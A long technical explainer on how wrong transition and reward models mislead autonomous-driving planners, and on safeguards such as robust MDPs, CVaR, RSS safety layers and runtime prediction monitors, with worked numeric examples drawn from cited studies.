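Suppose the ego vehicle is about to change lanes ahead of a car that is travelling at 25 m/s with open road in front of it. Under the IDM, with the exponent δ at its usual value of 4, the most aggressive driver modelled in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's planner would accelerate at 1.7 m/s². But the car's actual driver wants to travel at 44 m/s and has a maximum acceleration of 2.6 m/s², and so accelerates at 2.3 m/s². After three seconds, the car is about 3 metres further forward than in the planner's worst case. If the planner's worst-case gap was 5 metres, the actual gap is about 2 metres.

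Watching the driver for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the particle filter can only shift weight among the driver types it already contains. At most, it can put all the weight on the most aggressive of them.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured how much wrong assumptions worsened planning in their simulation of three quick lane changes on a motorway. They compared five planners that used the same basic search but treated the other drivers differently.

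| What the planner assumes about driver types | Result |
|---|---|
| Every driver is "normal" | Often reached the left lane, but with many unsafe situations |
| Each driver's type changes at random at every step | Safe, but never reached the left lane in more than 80% of runs |
| Each driver has the average type in the current belief | Usually better than the first two, but still overconfident |
| The type is uncertain now but known after one action (QMDP) | Better than using the average, unless traits were fully correlated |
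| The type stays uncertain and the car can learn about it (full POMDP) | Clearly the best when traits were independent, otherwise close to QMDP |

Each planner ran 5,000 times at each of five values of the safety penalty λ, and the results were compared with those of a planner that knew every driver's type. The planners could not choose actions that led to a crash, so their mistakes appeared as hard braking and very slow driving.

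Raising λ didn't always make up for a wrong model. Around λ = 2, a higher penalty made two of the simpler planners less safe. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute this to the extra time a more cautious car takes to finish its lane changes, which exposes it for longer to hazards its model can't predict. The number of hard-braking events per kilometre fell as λ rose, which supports this explanation. If that number fell from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, but the car needed 700 metres instead of 400, the average number of events per run would still rise from 0.2 to 0.28.

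They then made the planner's model wrong on purpose by keeping its original parameter ranges and scaling the width of the simulated drivers' ranges around the normal values by factors from 0.2 to 2.0. Drivers' time gaps, originally 1 to 2 seconds, ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds at a factor of 2 and from 1.4 to 1.6 seconds at a factor of 0.2.

When real drivers varied more than the planner assumed, performance fell well below that of a planner given every driver's true type. When they varied less, the wrong range barely reduced performance. This is probably because the particle filter can discard driver types that don't fit but can't add types outside the assumed range. Sunberg and Kochenderfer recommend assuming a wider range than the true one.

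That advice has been shown to work for only one kind of error. The simulated drivers and the planner's model both used the IDM and MOBIL equations, and the parameter ranges always had the same midpoint. The experiment so far doesn't cover a city where everyone drives more aggressively, or a driver distracted by a phone, which no IDM parameter describes.

Jin and colleagues' Vec-QMDP uses predicted paths instead of driver types. Its range of paths is too narrow if the other driver never speeds up in any of them.

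Replacing the equations with a learned model can introduce the opposite error, where the planner predicts too many collisions. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compared eight calibrated models of motorway drivers, and the data-driven models crashed and left the road far more often than the rule-based ones. A planner that searched with such a model would predict collisions in gaps that real drivers use safely, so it would wait.

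### Lasting traits treated as noise

In the motorway study, the planner that redrew each driver's type at every step was too cautious because it couldn't use its earlier observations. In the gap example, going is worth −10.5 when the driver is equally likely to be polite or impolite. If the driver has been dropping back for several seconds, a planner that treats each driver's type as fixed may assign a probability close to 1 to the driver being polite, which makes going worth about +4. A planner that redraws the type still uses the average for all drivers, so it waits.

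Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that an engineer would get this model by pooling recordings of all drivers and fitting an MDP whose state contains only positions and speeds.

The same mistake can also make a manoeuvre look safer than it is. Suppose a driver's acceleration differs from the forecast by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If the difference stays constant, the driver's position after six seconds has a standard deviation of 9 metres. If the model instead draws a new difference every 0.75 seconds, the errors partly cancel out and the standard deviation is only 3.7 metres. A planner that uses this model and keeps a margin of two standard deviations would leave about 7 metres when it needs 18.

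Excess caution can also be unsafe. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, 2026) tested aggressive, normal and cautious versions of a learned driving policy among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The aggressive version collided most often, but the cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one. They think the cautious version's hesitation in dense traffic provoked some of the collisions.

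### Counting on others to yield

A planner that uses ego-conditioned predictions, which change with the car's own plan, can easily overestimate how much other drivers will cooperate. People mostly merge ahead of drivers who make room, so a predictor trained on recorded merges may predict that the driver behind will brake after any merge the planner proposes, even one a few metres ahead of a faster car. Every merge then looks safe, and the planner picks the one that saves the most time.

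*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi et al., 2026) describes a leader–follower bias, in which a planner assumes that other drivers will adapt to whatever the ego vehicle does. In the paper's simulated motorway merge, planners with this bias overestimated other drivers' cooperation and collided. The paper's own planner samples several possible responses to each plan, so it can account for a driver who doesn't yield. But to save computing time, it draws each movement only from the most likely ones, so it gives no probability to the other driver holding speed if that isn't among them.

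Tests with people are small, and their results are less clear. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) used small-scale cars on a merging zone about 15 metres long. The planner had to work out which of two cars was friendly and would let the ego vehicle in. It assumed that the friendly car would yield according to a version of the IDM, but a person controlled how that car opened the gap. The planner still merged successfully in most trials. The person always made room when the ego vehicle tried to merge in front of the friendly car, so the planner was right that this driver would yield and wrong only about how.

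In a merging experiment from *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), drivers collided with an automated vehicle in 3% of trials and with another human driver in 1%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 14 collisions in total, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### Road users the car can't see

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a parked van at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps out from behind it, 15 metres ahead. With a half-second delay before braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 21 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. At 30 km/h, it would have stopped in 9 metres.

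Driving the last 30 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes 1.4 seconds longer. With the values in the gap example (1 point per second and 10,000 for a collision), slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of a pedestrian stepping out is more than about 1 in 7,000. A planner whose state includes only detected road users sets that chance to zero and never slows, however accurately it predicts their movements.

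Zhang (2024), in *Efficient and Anticipatory Behavior Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, adds "phantom" road users to a POMDP planner at the edges of what the car can see. In each step of the search, a phantom near a risky place such as a crosswalk emerges with probability

p = K(1 − d/D) + Δs/L

with a maximum of 1. K is a base probability for that kind of place, d is the phantom's distance from it, and D is the distance at which the first term reaches zero. Δs is the length of hidden road or path that comes into view during the step, and L is the length on which the planner expects to find one road user.

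If L is 50 metres and a step reveals 5 metres, the second term is 10%. Outside a school, where there might be a person every 10 metres, that term should be 50%. An engineer therefore has to check K and L for each kind of place.

The reward function can also make the car drive too fast past the van. Zhang's planner loses 100,000 points for hitting a visible road user but only 10,000 for hitting a phantom. Since its decision depends on the probability multiplied by the penalty, the smaller penalty has the same effect as dividing p by ten. If an engineer corrected p without checking the penalty, the car could still drive too fast.

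The opposite error, overestimating the danger, can keep the car from moving. In one of Zhang's simulations, a parked car hid part of a crosswalk. A planner that assumed someone would always emerge at the maximum speed never drove past the crosswalk. Zhang's planner crept forward, stopped when two pedestrians appeared, and continued after they had left the road.

### A simple model at a junction

Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, found that a POMDP planner could work well with a very simple transition model. The planner had to turn left or right at a T-junction without traffic lights. It assumed that each of the other cars kept either a constant speed or a constant acceleration and might switch between the two, but the simulated cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). For comparison, the team tested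 a simple rule under which the car enters the junction when approaching cars are more than 4.5 seconds away.

| Average over 1,000 runs | Right turn, planner | Right turn, rule | Left turn, planner | Left turn, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Successful crossings | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Time to cross | 10.65 s | 10.73 s | 10.37 s | 10.77 s |
| Braking by other traffic | 0.37 s | 0.12 s | 0.38 s | 0.19 s |

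Bouton and colleagues conclude that the planner is robust to differences between its model and the simulator. They suggest the mismatch may explain the left-turn collisions, because the predicted positions of other cars were off by an average of 2.15 metres after 2.5 seconds.

The results don't settle either point. Two collisions in 1,000 runs could easily be chance, and by the rule of three, even zero collisions in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of 0.3%. The comparison also favoured the 4.5-second rule, because the team had chosen that threshold to give no collisions in the same simulator.

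The planner's robustness may be partly due to how the other drivers reacted. Its model assumed that they didn't respond to the ego vehicle, but the simulated drivers did, which made the traffic more forgiving than the model predicted. Other cars braked for two to three times as long as they did with the simple rule. An impatient driver on a real road might not have made room.

The collision weight could also explain the left-turn collisions, even if the transition model were perfect. The reward function subtracts 2,000 points for a collision and about 20 for every second, and adds 100 for crossing. On left turns, the planner was 0.4 seconds faster than the rule, which is worth about 8 points. A collision loses 2,100 points, including the missed 100 for crossing, so a 0.2% chance of one lowers the expected score by only 4.2. Leaving aside discounting and the runs that timed out, the riskier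 driving therefore scores higher on average.

Bouton and colleagues also varied the penalty for each action. With a higher penalty, the car crossed sooner but collided more often. An engineer who saw only the collisions might have tried to improve the transition model when the problem was in the reward model.

### Why the highest-scoring action is often overrated

A planner picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates. Suppose nine manoeuvres, the number in Vec-QMDP, are equally good, and the model's estimates of their values are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the nine estimates would be about 7.4 points too high on average. With 100 manoeuvres, it would be 12.5 points too high, so considering more options can make the overestimate worse.

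This bias can turn errors that look harmless into bad decisions. Suppose there are 100 junctions, and at each one 0.7% of drivers fail to slow, which gives going a value of −2. Engineers estimate the rate separately for each junction from a limited number of recordings. Their estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

At about 25 of the junctions, the estimate falls below the break-even rate of 0.5%, so the car goes. The planner expects to gain 1.8 points on average each time, but it loses 2. At the other 75 junctions the car waits, so overestimates there don't offset the losses.

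On average, the planner forecasts a 0.7% chance that a driver will fail to slow, which matches the overall rate, so a calibration check that compared only these two figures would not reveal the problem. Engineers would have to look only at cases where the planner decided to go. In those cases, its average forecast is 0.3%, but drivers still fail to slow 0.7% of the time.

The bias is strongest for manoeuvres that people rarely attempt. For example, there are few recordings of merges into very small gaps, so the estimates of their value are noisy, and the noise will sometimes make such a merge look like the best option.

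### Mismatch tests with recorded traffic

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because a planner trained in simulated traffic can learn to exploit quirks of that traffic. To test for this, Distelzweig and colleagues trained a planner through self-play, in which copies of the same program control all the cars. They then ran it alongside other kinds of simulated drivers in 1,000 interactive scenes from the Waymo recordings.

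The planner learned to drive among copies of itself, where it caused almost no collisions. It caused at least ten times as many among IDM cars, and that rate did not improve steadily over 100 billion steps of training.

The overall scores are harder to interpret. A run scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. In the table, SMART is a neural network trained on human driving, and PDM is a rule-based planner that assumes everyone else will keep their speed.

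| Planner | Among IDM cars | Among self-play cars | Among SMART cars | Among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 24.0 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Self-play | 46.7 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| SMART | 27.7 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

The self-play planner's score fell by 22% when IDM cars replaced self-play cars. But the scores of PDM and SMART also fell by 17%, although neither had trained with self-play cars, so most of the drop seems to have occurred because IDM traffic is harder to drive in. The collision rates are better evidence that the self-play planner had adapted too closely to its training traffic.

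Changing the simulated traffic can also reverse the ranking of two planners. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars in recorded nuPlan scenes with cars controlled by a neural network trained on real traffic. On a set of difficult scenes, the score of PDM-Closed, the version of PDM used on nuPlan, fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while the score of PlanTF, which imitates human drivers, rose from 60.3 to 73.4. The network-controlled cars matched the recorded times to collision more closely than the IDM cars did, so the new ranking is probably more realistic.

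Some of that change may come from the scoring. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues which also found that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are. But the 2026 paper argues that some nuPlan measures reward staying close to the original human driver's path. When the surrounding cars react more, that path becomes harder to follow, and planners that don't imitate people lose points even if they drive well.

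Not every planner is this sensitive. CaRL, the planner built by Jaeger and colleagues, scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 among IDM cars. They report that planners trained by imitation did reasonably well in replayed traffic but had trouble adapting to IDM cars.

None of these is a POMDP planner. The ones that learned to drive have no explicit transition model whose probabilities an engineer could correct, but the traffic they trained on plays a similar role.

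### What the simulation lemma guarantees

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits how far a wrong model can distort the value of a policy. If V is the policy's true value, V̂ is its value in the model, and every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, then

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward for a step, and ε_T is the largest *L1 error* in the transition model. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of all possible next scenes. If the model wrongly shifts half a percentage point of probability from one scene to another, the L1 error is 0.01.

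The proof first bounds the error from a single step. The reward can be wrong by up to ε_R, and the model can put up to ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong scenes. At worst, this misplaced probability replaces the best possible future with the worst, which changes the value by 1/(1 − γ) per unit of probability. The same errors can recur at every later step, discounted by another factor of γ each time, so adding them up divides the one-step error by 1 − γ.

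Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, the best and worst possible values are 10,000 points apart, and the reward is correct. With an L1 error of 0.01, the lemma bounds the error in a policy's value at 950 points. Within that bound, a planner could overestimate one policy by 950 points and underestimate a better one by the same amount. It could therefore choose a policy worth up to 1,900 points less than the better one, whereas the gain from entering the gap is 5 points.

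To guarantee a loss of less than 5 points, the engineer would have to bring the L1 error below 0.000026. The model could then misplace no more than about 13 millionths of the probability at any step, an error far too small to confirm with the recordings described earlier.

Better mathematics helps only a little. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that the usual proof can end up counting more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. Their corrected bound is

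|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With the same numbers, it gives 868 points for one policy and 1,735 for a choice between policies. Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of MDPs whose values differ by exactly the amount in their formula, so nobody can improve the bound for a single policy without knowing more about the errors.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors matter less than transition errors, because the transition error term grows with the square of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This holds when the two errors are of similar size, but in driving the reward error can be much larger, since a collision penalty can easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

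The lemma is weak because it covers the worst case. In the gap example, the modelled chance of a collision is 0.04% and the true chance is 0.2%. If the only outcomes are collision and no collision, the L1 error is 0.0032, and the lemma's bound on the error in the value of going is about 300 points. The actual error is 16 points. The lemma also doesn't distinguish mistaking gentle braking for slightly firmer braking from mistaking a crash for a near miss, a distinction an engineer needs when deciding what to measure.

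### Which parameters to check first

A more useful test is to change one parameter at a time and see whether the planner picks a different action. The engineer collects scenes in which the planner has a real choice and works out a plausible range for each parameter. The planner then runs its search again with the parameter at each end of that range. If the chosen action changes from a to a' when the parameter changes to θ', the cost of having used the old value is

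loss = V(a', θ') − V(a, θ')

In the gap example, the planner starts with a value of +1 for going. The ranges in this table are illustrative.

| Quantity | Current value | Plausible range | Decision changes at | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the driver doesn't slow | 0.4% | 0.2–2% | 0.5% | 15 points |
| Chance of a collision if the driver doesn't slow | 10% | 5–20% | 12.5% | 3 points |
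| Collision penalty | 10,000 | 10,000–50,000 | 12,500 | 15 points |
| Time saved | 5 s | 4.5–5.5 s | 4 s | None |

A 25% increase in any of the first three would change the decision. They rank differently because the engineer is less certain about some than others. Timing the manoeuvre more precisely would be a waste of effort, since no plausible value changes what the car does.

The size of the largest loss doesn't reflect how likely that loss is. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that 0.2% of drivers fail to slow and a 30% chance that 2% do. The average is 0.74%, so the car should wait. If a study showed that the true rate was 0.2%, the car could go instead and gain 3 points. The engineer gives that result a 70% chance, so the study is worth up to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points per encounter, which statisticians call the *expected value of perfect information*. Multiplying this value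 by how often each kind of encounter occurs shows where new recordings would be most valuable.

Changing parameters one at a time can miss combinations that change the best decision. If the chance that the driver doesn't slow is 0.45% instead of 0.4%, the car should still go. It should also go if the chance of a collision when the driver doesn't slow is 11.5% instead of 10%. But if both are true, going is worth slightly less than waiting. Drawing all the parameters at random from their ranges many times would reveal such cases.

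The engineer also has to allow for randomness in the search, which can pick different actions in two runs with identical parameters. Using the same random numbers in both runs removes some of this noise. Repeating the search without changing anything shows how much is left.

If the model does not include hidden pedestrians, changing its parameters will not reveal the risk of one behind a van. The engineer can add a hidden pedestrian to the model with a small probability, such as 1 in 7,000, and see whether the car slows down. If it does, the real probability is worth measuring.

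Sunberg and Kochenderfer's experiments suggest that an engineer with limited recordings should find out how extreme drivers can be before studying which traits go together. Assuming too narrow a range of traits harmed the planners' performance considerably. Performance declined only gradually when planners assumed the wrong correlation between traits, for example that fast drivers are no more likely than others to follow closely when in fact they always do.

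## What keeps the car safe when its model is wrong?

Validation can reduce the errors in a planner's model but cannot remove them all. Engineers can also have the planner allow for a range of models, put a separate program between the planner and the controls, and monitor the car's predictions while it drives. Each protection offers some guarantee, but only under an assumption that also needs checking.

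### Planning for the worst model in a set

A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with a set of them. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe planning with such a set as a game. The planner picks an action, and an opponent called "nature" picks the model in the set under which that action turns out worst. The value of a scene s is

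V(s) = max_a min_T Σ T(s' | s, a) [ R(s, a, s') + γV(s') ]

where the minimum covers every model T in the set. If the true model is in the set, the car's expected reward is at least V(s).

In an *interval* MDP, each outcome has a lowest and a highest possible probability. To find the worst case, the planner gives every outcome its lowest probability, then adds the remaining probability to the worst outcome up to its limit, then to the next worst, and so on until none is left. Suppose a merge can end in three ways, and waiting is worth 0.

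| Outcome | Score | Best estimate | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −10,000 | 0.02% | 0.01–0.05% | 0.05% |
| Hard braking by the other car | −20 | 4% | 1–8% | 8% |
| Clean merge | +5 | 95.98% | 90–99% | 91.95% |

Merging is worth +2 with the best estimates and −2 in the worst case. An ordinary planner therefore goes, and a robust one waits.

Engineers can calculate the ranges from data. One standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If a share q̂ of n independent drivers fail to slow, the true share is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

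q̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Suppose 4 of 2,000 drivers fail to slow. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 2.9% on the failure rate, and at that rate going in the gap example is worth −24. The inequality takes no account of how rare the event is. An exact binomial calculation from the same data gives a limit of 0.46%, at which going is worth +0.4. With Hoeffding's inequality, the engineer would need about 166,000 approaches to bring the limit below the break-even rate of 0.5%.

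Another common set limits the L1 error of the whole distribution. If that limit is 0.01, the worst case moves half a percentage point of probability to a collision. This lowers the expected reward by about 50 points, so the car would never enter a gap to save 5 seconds.

Wider ranges also don't add outcomes that the model leaves out, because the standard algorithms require every model in the set to allow the same outcomes. If the planner's model leaves out crashes between two other cars, so does every other model in the set.

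Much of the excess caution comes from letting the worst-case model change at every step. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a car, overtakes it and merges in front. It loses 10 points while following if the other driver is timid, and 10 points while merging if the other driver is aggressive. No driver is both, so the real worst case is a loss of 10 points, but the planner prepares for 20. Requiring the worst-case model to stay the same for the whole drive would avoid this, but the calculation is then NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

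The same idea extends to POMDPs. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) describes models with ranges on transition and observation probabilities, so a planner can allow for a speed tracker that is noisier than expected. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's tests, assuming too wide a range of drivers reduced performance only slightly, because the planner could learn each driver's type. A max-min planner, however, may keep preparing for the worst case in the range.

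In an early driving experiment, planning for the worst case did not lower the average return. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, simulated a roundabout in which the other cars' destinations were hidden from the ego vehicle. Their planner scored each complete sequence of actions under every possible set of destinations, and only then took the lowest score. Over 100 runs, its worst return was 8.99, against 2.09 for a planner that assumed one randomly drawn model was correct. Its average return was 10.78, against 8.85 for that planner and 10.84 for one given the true model.

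A second method predicts the whole range of positions each car could reach and assumes the worst one at every moment. When the destinations were known but the driving styles weren't, it raised the worst return from 1.99 to 7.88.

The design of both comparisons favours the robust planners. A planner that relies on a randomly chosen model is easy to beat, and the simulated drivers always came from the set of models. Leurent and colleagues didn't test a POMDP planner that weighs all the models and learns which one fits.

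### Giving each model a weight

The max-min rule ignores how likely each model is. A *Bayesian* planner weights each model by its probability and averages over all of them. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a compromise that averages over only the worst possibilities, up to a share the engineer chooses. Suppose that, given the recordings, there is a 95% chance that 0.2% of drivers fail to slow and a 5% chance that 2% do.

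| What the planner averages over | Rate it uses | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (Bayesian) | 0.29% | +2.1 |
| The worst half | 0.38% | +1.2 |
| The worst tenth | 1.1% | −6 |
| Only the worst model (max-min) | 2% | −15 |

The car goes if the share is above 30%. That threshold is a judgement about acceptable risk, like the collision penalty, and the result also depends on the 95% and 5% figures being correct.

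Engineers can also apply CVaR to the outcomes under a single model. In the gap example, averaging over the worst 1% of outcomes has the same effect as multiplying the collision penalty by 100. This makes the car more careful, but if the model's collision probability is five times too low, the planner still underestimates the danger by the same factor.

If the set contains a few complete models, such as one for each city, the planner can treat the correct one as a hidden part of the state. Suilen and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into a POMDP. The planner can then use the surrounding traffic to learn which city's model fits.

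None of these methods helps much when the truth lies outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) tests this with a simplified task built from driving-dataset images, in which a program chooses an action given a set of possible hazards ahead, to the left and to the right. The max-min rule's losses began to rise once the sets could miss the truth more than about 3% of the time, while the paper's own decision rule stayed stable.

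### A layer that blocks dangerous actions

A separate safety layer restricts the planner's actions without using its probabilities. The simplest kind removes any action after which the car could no longer stop in time. At 50 km/h, the car from the parked-van example needs about 21 metres to stop, and it travels another 10 metres during one 0.75-second step. The layer therefore removes "hold speed" when a stationary obstacle is less than 31 metres away.

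The layer needs an assumption about how a moving obstacle will move. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the best-known set of such assumptions, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

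For a car at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The formula assumes that the car in front brakes at up to b_max. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, speeds up by at most a_acc in the meantime, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance that the front car covers.

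Take two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 5 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front. These are illustrative values. The distance is

12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 − 39.1 ≈ 41 metres

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make the *proper response*: accelerate at no more than a_acc during the response time, then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If the rear car has stopped, it must stay stopped. When several cars are nearby, each one limits the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the layer applies the strictest limit.

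The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction. A crash can't happen at a safe distance. When the distance first becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room for the proper response, so it either regains a safe distance or stops in time. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe again.

### The layer's numbers are assumptions too

The proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than b_max, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, if that car brakes at 10 m/s² and the ego vehicle makes the weakest response the rules allow, the ego vehicle hits it at about 9 m/s. A high b_max makes the assumption safer, but an unlimited one would require the ego vehicle to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still.

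| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 41 m |
| Car in front can brake at 10 m/s² | 49 m |
| Car in front can brake at only 6 m/s² | 28 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 60 m |
| Ego vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s² | 86 m |
| Car in front can stop instantly | 80 m |

An engineer therefore has to check these numbers against traffic, vehicles and roads, as with a transition model. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how road users will move, estimates RSS limits from recorded tracks instead of using fixed values, partly to reduce excess caution. But recordings only show how hard drivers braked, and they may have been able to brake much harder. Smoothing the tracks lowers the measured braking further. If smoothing reduced a value of 8 m/s² to 6, the safe distance would shrink from 41 metres to 28.

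According to *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), the environment can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle follows RSS. For example, if the car in front has just left a long slippery stretch and the ego vehicle is still on it, able to brake at only 3 m/s², the 41-metre gap between them is 45 metres too short.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values determine what every driver may assume about the others. There is more on this in the section on standards.

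### Can the layer replace validation of the planner?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a strong case for relying on the layer. They want self-driving cars to be 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving after every change to the planning software. Simulation doesn't solve this either, because a simulator that matches reality for one planner may not match it for the next. A new planner might occasionally do something odd and confuse human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model.

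The RSS proof holds for any planner that obeys the layer. A bad transition model would then make the ride slower and less comfortable, but it couldn't make the car cause a crash. Engineers could concentrate on validating the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough for that.

According to Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, the RSS rules apply to 37 types of situation that preceded about 99.4% of American light-vehicle crashes. That figure doesn't show how many of those crashes RSS would prevent. It also comes from a 2004 database of crashes involving human drivers, and self-driving cars may crash in other ways.

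The main objection to RSS is that it guarantees only that the car won't cause a crash, so the car can still be in one. If the layer brakes hard and the driver behind runs into the ego vehicle, that driver is responsible under the rules. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, notes that proper responses may be quite harsh. How often the car makes them depends largely on the planner.

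Suppose a planner expects too much cooperation and keeps moving into gaps that are too short, so the layer brakes hard once every 10 kilometres. If one in 50,000 of these hard stops ends in a rear-end collision, the car has one such collision every 500,000 kilometres, even though the layer works perfectly. These collisions alone would make the car's rate slightly worse than the one given earlier for human drivers in Michigan.

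The planner also needs to account for what the safety layer will do. If the search assumes that a merge takes three seconds but the layer brakes halfway through, the car may end up across two lanes in a position that the planner never evaluated.

Some situations also fall outside the layer's rules. For example, a proof for two cars in one lane doesn't cover an undetected pedestrian. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenes, points out that a driver may be able to steer around a crash that braking alone can't prevent. A layer that can only brake wouldn't avoid that crash.

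A safety layer can therefore reduce how much evidence engineers need about the planner's most severe errors. They still have to measure how often the layer intervenes and what happens behind the car when it does.

### Was the intervention necessary?

An intervention changes what happens next, so the recording doesn't show whether there would have been a crash without the intervention. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) proposes judging an intervention by comparing the prediction that triggered it with what happened afterwards.

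A simple emergency-braking program was run on drone recordings of German traffic. The program predicts movement up to five seconds ahead and calls for partial braking when a predicted collision is less than 1.6 seconds away. It couldn't brake any of the cars because the recordings were fixed.

For each event, Betschinske and Peters reconstructed what would have happened if the driver had not reacted. In the reconstruction, the other road user moved as recorded, and the ego vehicle followed its recorded path but kept the acceleration it had at the moment of the prediction. They counted the prediction as right if the two touched.

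The program's predictions were right in 36 of the 204 usable events and wrong in 168 (82%). Because the program was deliberately basic, this share is weak evidence about commercial systems. The program never called for braking in 35,961 kilometres of motorway driving in highD, but it did so about once every 3.6 kilometres at the inD junctions, not counting events whose tracks ended too early to judge.

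Three people with a background in automotive engineering also judged the events. On average, their ratings were closer to the rule's verdicts than to each other's. But in 18 of the 36 cases where the prediction was right, a change in acceleration of much less than 1 m/s² would have prevented the collision, so emergency braking was hardly necessary. The method also assumes that the other road user would not have reacted, which is less plausible for a planner that looks 30 seconds ahead.

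### Watching the predictions on the road

The car can check its predictions while it drives. Betschinske and Peters cite a 2020 patent for a monitor that compares a driving function's predictions with later predictions or observations and switches the function off if they differ too much.

A probabilistic planner needs a different test, because an event with a probability of 0.4% should happen occasionally. Suppose the model predicts that 0.4% of drivers will fail to slow, and an engineer wants to know whether the true rate is 2%. Each driver who fails to slow multiplies the evidence for 2% over 0.4% by 5, and each driver who slows multiplies it by 0.984. If the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 100, and the encounters are independent, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

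If the true rate is 2%, the alarm comes after roughly 280 encounters. By then, a car that merged every time would have had about 0.6 collisions on average. Pooling data from a fleet triggers the alarm sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of risky merges needed to trigger it. A monitor that also counts hard braking and small gaps can react earlier, if those events reliably indicate the same error.

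Other monitors try to recognise an unfamiliar scene before anything goes wrong. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) estimates how much uncertainty in a learned driving policy comes from its training data and from how the network was fitted, and protects the car when that uncertainty is high. Such a monitor can miss errors when the network's estimated uncertainty is low, and the IDM gives no uncertainty estimate at all, even when the driver it is modelling is looking at a phone.

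A monitor can also estimate the chance that the car will stay safe, as the neural network in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* does for a simulated racing car. The network misclassified 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe when the images were familiar and 52.8% when they were distorted.

The network then adjusted itself during use. It made several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and changed its own settings to make its answers more consistent and more confident. This cut the share from 52.8% to 7.1%, and from 18.3% to 9.2% for a small physical car on a two-lane track.

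These experiments mainly tested distortions that arise when a network predicts future images, and they contained no other traffic. In a truly new situation, pushing the network towards confident answers could make the safety estimates worse. They are also too coarse for a decision like the one in the gap example. For the racing car, the conformal bounds on their error averaged 9 percentage points either way. A car could use such an estimate to slow down when its chance of staying safe drops to 70%, but not to tell a risk of 0.4% from one of 2%.

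### Feeding surprises back into the model

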